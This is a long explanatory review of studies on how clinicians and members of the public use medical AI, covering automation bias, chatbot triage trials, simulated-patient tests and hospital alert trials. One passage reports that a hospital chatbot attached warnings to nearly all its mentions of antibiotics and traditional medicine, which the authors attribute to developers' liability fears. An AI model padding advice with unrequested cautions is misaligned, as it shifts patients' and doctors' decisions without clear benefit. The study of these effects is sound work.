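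The same thing happened when CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought a citation supported it. So 15 of the 17 harmful reversals involved a citation that seemed to support the wrong answer. According to Chanda and colleagues, a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that decides the question, and physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

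The gap is large, but it is based on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign the citations. A physician already inclined to believe CORA's answer might both read the citation generously and change their mind. If so, removing the citation would have little effect. Testing this would require an experiment that randomly pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, and includes some answers with no citation. Chanda's team recommends such an experiment.

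### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Researchers have known for some time that wrong AI advice can mislead specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as part of its main evidence that readers' accuracy falls sharply when an AI's suggestions are wrong. LLMs raise the same concern for diagnosis as a whole, and doctors can often choose whether to consult them.

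Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the advice unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

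The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice did not affect scores on the three cases where the advice had no flaws, it lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

Qazi's team attributes the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information ordinarily has this effect. A doctor who reads a misprinted textbook or listens to a mistaken colleague will also make more errors, and nobody would attribute those to automation. On this view, the trial shows only that bad advice makes diagnosis worse, which was already known.

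The objection is right about the name. To show that clinicians respond differently because the text comes from a machine, a trial would need a control group that receives the same flawed text but believes a human colleague wrote it. If both groups did equally badly, the effect would not be due to automation.

Both groups in this trial had AI advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice leaves doctors worse off than no advice, which matters more to a hospital than how the two groups compare. The 14-point difference could partly reflect how much AI helped the control group. In an earlier American trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using only conventional resources scored 74% on written cases, close to the 73.3% scored by Qazi's flawed-advice group. The doctors and cases were different, so this comparison proves little, but it shows why a group without AI advice would have been useful.

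*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but displayed them only in a randomly chosen share of cases. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors submitted the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

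Showing doctors the wrong advice accounted for only 17 points of their 55.8% agreement with it, so most of that agreement would have occurred anyway. Some cases are misleading, and a doctor and an AI may well make the same mistake about them. Counting every match as automation bias would have overstated the effect more than threefold. Even the 17 points could be chance (the odds ratio was 2.08, with an interval from 0.89 to 5.19). The assistant did help overall, with the right diagnosis among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

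### Whether experience corrects a wrong label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn to ignore bad advice when they can see how their patients fare. It reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 people who said they were physicians. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

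In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". But physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, on a scale where the correct answer was 50 for both.

Some arithmetic suggests how following the label could make it seem correct. With 89% of them treated, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, of whom 56% were treated. A physician who looked only at total recoveries would see what the AI had predicted, because the physician had followed the prediction. Physicians could avoid this mistake by comparing treated with untreated patients within each group, but with 89% treated, only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive"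 patients went without the drug.

In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero. Here they had left many patients untreated and could have seen them recover at the same rate as the treated ones.

These results also bear on the dispute about automation bias. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, who were not told that the labels came from an AI. In the first of the new experiments, physicians' opinions of AI did not predict how much they followed the labels. Both findings fit the idea that people trust a plausible label whatever its source, although no experiment has compared how doctors respond to labels from an AI and from a human. The task was also very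 artificial. In practice, doctors know more about a patient than one label, and the participants had no reason to doubt that someone had checked the AI.

Telling people directly that the advice was wrong may not be enough either. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases with AI recommendations, 11 of them wrong, and revealed after each case whether the recommendation had been right. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones but often accepted them anyway, which a survey of trust alone would have missed. Participants never gave their own answer first, so it is unclear how many of them would have made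 the same mistakes without the AI.

### Training, explanations and nudges

All the physicians in Qazi's trial had taken the AI course, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

Showing doctors an AI's reasons may not be enough for them to spot bad ones. In an earlier experiment, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians deliberately biased models, and explanations did not reliably protect them. A fluent explanation may even make wrong advice more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care physicians, used a dermatology AI that gave plain-language explanations. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the AI more whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people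 with clinical training.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested behavioural nudges in a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians, who worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, which both groups received. One group also got a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averaged from three LLMs of different families. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

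Because both groups received the same flawed advice, this is a fair test of the reminder and the traffic light together, but it doesn't separate their effects. The word "nudge" also understates what the traffic light provided. A red light in effect showed the physician that the output of other AI models cast doubt on the answer. This is new evidence about the case, and a physician could act on it without being any less biased.

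The researchers had planted the errors, so the other models had a good chance of spotting mistakes that none of them would have made. If ChatGPT made its own mistake, perhaps because the case was misleading, the other models could easily make it too and show a green light. The method needs to be tested on natural errors before a hospital relies on it.

### Good advice that physicians leave out

Remedies that make doctors more suspicious of AI could also make them ignore good advice, which they already do often. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

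Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases but changed how doctors worked with the model. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its view with the doctor's and comment on the disagreements. Of the 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own answers first scored 82%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%.

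The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), reports that the 75% was the average for the first answers of clinicians who saw the AI second, not the result of a separate randomised group. Their gain after seeing the AI therefore includes any improvement they would have made just by looking again. Everett and colleagues think the new way of working explains why their results were better than those in Goh's trial, but the two trials recruited different doctors at different times, so this is only a reasonable guess.

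Their transcripts also showed that the AI partly repeated the clinician's opinion, although it was supposed to form its own first. In a sample of cases where the clinician had answered first, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. Among clinicians who saw the AI's opinion after giving their own, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases and down in 12 (about 8%).

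In a larger study, *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) built 100 cases from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Then 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any tool they liked. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions. Because each physician worked under all three, differences between physicians could not explain the result.

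Physicians scored modestly higher when AI was available, even though some didn't use it, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often recommended something appropriate that the physician left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all its recommendations to their own, their plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or GPT-5.4's. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case.

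The main loss in this study came from advice that physicians didn't use, but that doesn't mean they should accept all of it. When Wu's team tested 24 AI systems without physicians, following their recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%.

### What planted errors and written cases leave out

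A hospital cannot use any of these experiments to estimate how many patients wrong advice will harm. That number depends first on how often the advice is wrong, and researchers who plant errors set that rate themselves. They made the advice wrong in half the cases in the nudge trial and for Qazi's flawed-advice group, in 11 of 21 cases for Choudhury's nurses and physicians, and in five of 24 for Küper's dermatologists. CORA's errors were not planted and affected 92 of 736 decisions (12.5%), but the questions were chosen partly because CORA had found enough evidence to answer them.

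With CORA, doctors gave up a correct answer in 35% of the cases in which wrong advice contradicted it. At that rate, 1,000 decisions would produce 175 harmful reversals if such conflicts arose in half of all cases, and seven if they arose in 2%. It isn't safe to assume that the rate would be the same in both settings, because doctors have good reason to stay alert when they catch the AI in an error every few minutes but may stop checking after a month without seeing one.

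Natural errors also occur in different cases from planted ones. CORA was wrong in 20% of the decisions that physicians initially got wrong and in 9% of those they initially got right. A planted error need not follow that pattern. It may appear in an easy case where any doctor would notice it, or be harder to spot than any error the system would make by itself.

Most planted errors are also incorrect statements, such as a false diagnosis. In the NOHARM tests, however, more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions of a test, treatment or follow-up. To catch an omission, a doctor has to notice that something is absent from a list that otherwise looks fine. Failing to notice is the second form of automation bias, and these experiments provide little evidence about it.

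A written case also stops when the participant submits an answer, before a new blood result or a pharmacist could expose a mistake. Some harms, such as deskilling (the loss of unaided skill after working with AI), take longer to appear than an experiment lasts. To learn how often clinicians adopt harmful advice in practice, researchers have to watch them treat patients, as they have done in Kenya.

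## Experiments with members of the public who use chatbots

Clinicians can check an AI system's advice against their training and the patient in front of them. Someone at home with a bad headache has to decide, without that training, which details to type, which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe and whether to go to hospital, usually with nobody to correct them.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, run between August and October 2024. Each participant worked through one or two of ten written scenarios as though the symptoms were their own. The scenarios included a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly out of breath (University of Oxford, 2026).

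Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. The three doctors who wrote the scenarios all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on their list, even if it also included wrong ones.

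The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
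|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

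The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If 34.5% of the chatbot users had named one, that ratio would put the control group at about 48%. The control group was also more likely to name a condition from the doctors' list of dangerous ones. The groups did not clearly differ in choosing a level of care. About 43% of all responses on level of care were right, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

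Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the trial, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." This fairly summarizes the figures people usually quote, which are for naming a condition. It fits less well with the figures for choosing the right level of care, which probably matters more to a patient than the name of the disease. The models alone chose the right level in 56.3% of cases on average, so a participant who gave the model's unaided answer every time would still have been wrong in more than 40% of cases.

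### What users left out and what they ignored

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 94.9% of answers when the model had the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants, a drop of some 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversations and the participants' final answers.

Bean's team read 30 conversation transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of these, the participant never gave the rest. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. One participant deliberately held back details to test the chatbot.

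The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Another model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were incidental to the case.

The second loss is larger, and part of it comes from how the researchers scored the answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants' final answers listed an average of only 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Wrong guesses did not lower the score, so participants who tried to choose were at a disadvantage, while someone who copied out everything the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%. But participants also chose badly, since their 38.7% was only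 slightly better than the 34% or so expected from picking the chatbot's suggestions at random. The control group did better under the same scoring rule.

Of the three models, Command R+ scored lowest at naming relevant conditions when tested without users and highest in conversations with them, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, a buyer who ranked the models by their scores without users would have learned little about which one helped people most.

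### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. Their exam scores were higher than the participants' scores for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants scored below 20%. A higher exam score on a topic did not reliably mean that participants did better on it.

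Simulated patients did much better than people, though they seem a closer substitute because they involve a conversation. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time.

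A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people find hard. To test this, the researchers fitted a line relating simulated to human scores, where a slope of 1 would mean that human scores rose as much as simulated ones. For choosing care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so higher simulated scores did not go with higher human scores. The simulated patients also varied far less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

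These results come from one patient prompt and one model, and a better simulator might come closer. Developers have good reason to want one, since studies with people are expensive. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated consultations, cites the Oxford trial as a reason to run simulations before such studies. It found that trainee doctors who questioned a simulated patient diagnosed 29 of 60 difficult cases, compared with 16 for the LLM. One model stopped after five turns and was right a quarter of the time.

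Sivanathan and colleagues describe a similar use of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the patient supplied only a fifth of the full history, models reported that they could not yet decide in 13.8% of cases, up from 5.2% with a complete history. Simulation can evidently expose a model that asks too few questions, and developers should use it for that. But most of the loss in the Oxford trial happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, and a simulated patient doesn't misjudge advice in the way a person does. Testing whether a better simulator has fixed this would require comparing it with real users, so the human study would still be necessary.

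### Acted symptoms, old models and a control group with a search engine

The participants in the Oxford trial acted out written scenarios and were not ill themselves. A person with a real headache can answer a question about it by paying attention to the pain, but a participant could only reread the scenario. Real patients may also be frightened, and Bean's team deliberately left fear out of the trial to avoid putting anyone at risk. The percentages may therefore be quite different among real patients. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the control group was acting too, although acting could have made chatbots in particular harder to use because they, unlike the other tools, ask the user questions.

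The control group could search the web, so the trial tested whether chatbots improve on what people already do. That is the right comparison for a health service deciding whether to recommend a chatbot. The comparison would be difficult to repeat now because search engines show answers written by LLMs.

A more serious problem is that all three models date from 2024, and much better ones have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but doubt that higher benchmark scores will automatically help users. If users' omissions and choices cause most of the loss, more medical knowledge alone won't recover it, but a model that asks better questions and gives one clear recommendation might.

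In an experiment in Germany, reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people without medical training to judge how urgently someone needed care, based on real patients' descriptions of their own symptoms. Participants answered once, then again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT, so answering twice does not seem to improve accuracy by itself.

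The researchers had entered each description into ChatGPT in full and showed participants the result, so nobody could leave out a symptom. ChatGPT still didn't help. In separate interviews, some people who had used the two systems said they felt overwhelmed by the information, and some wanted to know how certain the advice was. The trial also used a model from early 2024, and because participants could not ask follow-up questions, it provides little evidence about live conversation.

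### Newer systems that interview the user

*Towards Better Health Conversations*, by Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), reports four small studies, with 163 people in total, of how people use LLMs for their own health questions. In a randomised, blinded comparison, participants rated a chatbot that led the conversation by seeking more context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one.

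In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people described real symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis. The researchers counted a case as correct if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one the person later reported receiving from a clinician. The four versions that asked follow-up questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one, and each was also more accurate individually.

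Because the study assigned the versions at random, it is good evidence that asking users questions recovers information they would otherwise leave out. It also found the chatbot more accurate than clinicians, but the clinicians could only read the chatbot's transcripts and could not ask questions of their own. Only 1,228 participants (9%) reported a diagnosis, and some of them may have remembered it wrongly. The main limitation is that the study scored the chatbot's list of five diagnoses but did not measure which one the user believed or whether the user then sought the right care. The Oxford trial found its larger loss at those later steps.

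In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied people using chatbots to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Participants used either a plain chatbot or a structured version with instructions to gather their history, explain what to expect and help them list questions. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among survey respondents, 73.8% felt prepared after using the structured version, compared with 57.0% after the plain one. Clinicians who did not know which version they were judging also rated the structured version's help as more comprehensive.

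However, the clinicians' ratings and the users' own were not significantly correlated. The test was for a correlation above a moderate level, so a weak one may exist. Even so, a developer can't assume that satisfied users have received good advice. Google randomly assigned 5,960 people, but the analysis covers only 802, mainly because most of the others never started a conversation. The study also had no comparison group that prepared without AI.

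The closest repeat of the Oxford trial is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. According to its registry entry, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases, gave a diagnosis and a level of care, consulted either DeepSeek or a search engine, and answered again. The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

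Its rules for excluding people could bias the comparison. The researchers drop anyone in the search group who finishes in under three minutes, but the limit for the DeepSeek group is six. Someone who rushes through in four minutes and does badly would therefore lower only the search group's results. A chatbot may take longer to use, which could explain the different limits, but an intention-to-treat analysis would be fairer.

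It isn't known whether the gap has narrowed. Chatbots that interview people get more of the information they need, which probably reduces the first loss. But the newer studies with results do not measure whether people choose the right care more often with a recent chatbot than with a search engine. An earlier review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found four studies of how well LLMs judge urgency, but patients did not enter their own symptoms in any of them.

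### A chatbot before a hospital appointment

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that real patients took more away from a chatbot than the Oxford results might suggest. The experiment ran for a month at a large public hospital in China, which had over 10,000 outpatient visits in that time. A random half of the patients booked with participating doctors received access to an LLM chatbot before their appointment.

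Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, from a baseline of 23%. Only 17% of them had opened it. If access affected only the patients who used the chatbot, dividing by 0.17 gives a fall of 27 points in prescriptions and a rise of 16 points in tests among users, which are large changes for one conversation to produce.

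One explanation comes from the conversation logs, in which the chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a harmful drug than an unnecessary test. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' views.

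It is unclear whether patients benefited. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. The researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term. Patients with access to the chatbot reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, although the survey samples were small. Pre-deployment testing that marked each of the chatbot's statements as safe or unsafe would probably have missed these effects, because a warning about side effects is sound advice and the effect appears only when thousands of patients bring the same caution to their doctors.

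### Testing a consumer product without consumers

Most safety tests of health chatbots still involve no users. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed 888 answers from four public chatbots and judged between 5% and 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a health service that OpenAI had launched that January. They wrote 60 cases, varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, and asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department immediately.

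The 64 responses came from only four cases: two conditions, each presented with and without test results. One, an asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency. The 52% error rate therefore mostly reflects how it handled a single kind of asthma attack, and is a poor estimate of how often it would fail in emergencies generally.

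Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, also blame the form of the question. The test had required a single-letter answer and forbidden clarifying questions. The researchers gave the same four cases to six other leading models but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. With the original wording, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses. After the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. But every one of those answers recommended same-day care, and the four-level scale had no category between "within 24–48 hours" and "now".

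This is a strong criticism of the 52% figure, but it doesn't show that the chatbots are safe. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. A doctor would call such an answer sensible, but it protects a frightened person with asthma only if they do the check and then act on it. Neither study can show whether they would.

### Loneliness, therapy and crises

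Ramaswamy's team also tested 14 cases of people with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line, but it did so in only four. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood results. Researchers can find a fault like this without recruiting users, but they need an experiment with people to learn how weeks of conversation affect someone's mood.

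Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised study of chatbot use and loneliness. They randomly assigned adults to use a chatbot by text or voice, and to discuss different kinds of subject with it. They measured harm with questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to do worse on these measures. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness could have led to heavier use as easily as the reverse. Every group used a chatbot, so the study could not show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

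The Therabot trial (2025) tested a therapy chatbot in adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms improved more in the group that used the chatbot than in the group on a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because the people on it get no attention and know they are missing something. The trial therefore does not show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist, or better than an equally engaging program with no therapeutic content. Staff monitored the conversations for harm and stepped in when they saw a danger. That was the right way to treat the volunteers, but it means the trial tested a chatbot under human supervision, which most companion chatbots don't have.

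Researchers also tend to keep the people most at risk out of their studies. Tan and colleagues excluded anyone with a known mental health disorder, and had software and then clinicians screen out conversations that suggested one. An ethics committee would probably insist on something similar in a trial of companion chatbots. A trial can therefore find a chatbot harmless to stable volunteers even if it is dangerous to someone who is becoming delusional, as some case reports suggest. Four weeks may also be too short for someone to become dependent on a chatbot or drift away from friends.

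Serious harm may be too rare for a trial to detect. If 1,000 volunteers complete a trial and none is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. A harm that affected one in 100,000 of them would affect 2,300 people, but a trial of 1,000 similar users would have about a 1% chance of including even one.

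## Randomised trials in hospitals and screening programmes

Most of the experiments with clinicians and members of the public ended when a participant gave an answer. In a hospital trial, researchers can follow patients until they recover, die or return with a cancer that screening missed. Such trials are slow and expensive, and their results have often differed from those expected from the tool's accuracy.

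### An accurate kidney alert that did not help

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects about 15% of hospital patients. Doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms. Many hospitals have programmed their record systems to warn doctors about it, assuming that a warning could do little harm. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested such warnings on 6,030 patients at six American hospitals.

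The alert followed a fixed rule, without machine learning. It fired if a patient's blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, rose by 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours or reached 1.5 times its lowest level of the previous seven days. The trial is still relevant to AI because AI alerts often reach doctors through the same kind of pop-up window.

The record system randomly assigned each patient to one of two groups. In one group, the pop-up appeared whenever a doctor or anyone else who could write orders opened the patient's chart. In the other, the system recorded the alerts but did not display them. The pop-up linked to a menu of tests but gave no advice about the patient, and nurses and pharmacists never saw it. The system generated 226,316 alerts, including the hidden ones, or about 38 per patient.

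Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, received dialysis or progressed to a more severe stage of kidney injury. The risk ratio was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). This interval excludes the 20% reduction Wilson's team had hoped for.

Making the alert more accurate would not have improved the trial's result. The alert used the standard medical definition of acute kidney injury, so it was almost always correct by definition. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have the condition, because of laboratory errors. A test on stored records would have produced a nearly perfect score but would not have predicted the result.

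Doctors responded to the alert, but only slightly. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the other group, and urine tests for 17.0% and 14.9%. They also recorded the diagnosis more often (70% against 63%), but consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups.

### Whether the alert killed patients

The overall result concealed a large difference between hospitals:

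| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | Usual care | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

Chance may explain some or all of this difference. Before the alert went live at the hospitals where the harm later appeared, Wilson's team wrote a plan to compare the hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, so a striking difference is weaker evidence when the grouping is chosen afterwards. A test that compared all six hospitals without grouping them gave a P value of 0.05, which means that differences at least this large would appear in about one trial in 20 even if the alert had the same effect everywhere.

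The table gives another reason for caution about the apparent harm. At the non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients in the alert group died, compared with about 32 expected at the usual-care rate, which suggests that the alert caused about 27 deaths. The same calculation for the teaching hospitals suggests that it prevented about 27. The evidence of harm is stronger, because 27 extra deaths among 379 patients is a much bigger change than 27 fewer among 2,680. Still, accepting the harm at face value but not the benefit would need a justification.

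Other evidence makes chance a less likely explanation. The usual-care patients at the non-teaching hospitals died at the same rate as similar patients there two years earlier, so their death rate was not unusually low. In the team's previous trial, at a different hospital, slightly more patients died with an alert than without one (7.7% against 7.1%), though chance could easily produce a difference that small. Adjusting for age, severity of illness and other characteristics reduced the risk ratio for death at the non-teaching hospitals from 1.82 to 1.58. The patients in the alert group there were therefore probably somewhat sicker to begin with, but this doesn't explain all of the excess deaths.

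If the alert did cause deaths, nobody knows how. Wilson's team suspected that doctors had given too much fluid, which can overload the heart and lungs. They also considered drugs, specialist consultations, the seniority of whoever saw the alert, and alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings when there are too many. Adjusting for each factor did not reduce the excess deaths, but with only 92 deaths at the two hospitals, this analysis could easily miss a real cause. The team could not test its remaining ideas. The alert may have distracted doctors from something more urgent or pushed them to act when they should have waited, and teaching hospitals may have more safeguards against a bad order.

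Wilson and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating, which seems right. They had been allowed to enrol patients without asking for consent because the trial was assumed to pose minimal risk. They write that this assumption "proved incorrect", which goes further than their evidence. An independent board reviewed the data four times during the trial but did not analyse the hospitals separately, so it could not have noticed the deaths at two of them.

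Randomised trials of these alerts have had less favourable results than studies without randomisation. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, the report of a later trial, counts ten earlier studies without randomisation, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients. The three earlier randomised trials were less favourable and raised the possibility of harm. Hospitals that introduce an alert often improve their kidney care in other ways at the same time, so comparing patients before and after means attributing all of the improvement to the alert. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. Kidney injury progressed less often with alerts, but more patients received dialysis.

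One plausible reason for the failure is that the pop-up didn't tell doctors what to do. Wilson later ran a trial with more than 5,000 patients in which the alert was only for people taking drugs that could worsen their kidney injury. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that doctors stopped the drugs more often and that outcomes improved in a subgroup of patients. The change in prescribing supports this explanation, but the subgroup result needs the same caution as the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals.

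### An electrocardiogram warning and fewer deaths

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a neural network that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying soon. The trial involved 15,965 patients in Taiwan and the 39 physicians who treated them. The researchers randomly assigned individual patients, so a physician could have patients in both groups.

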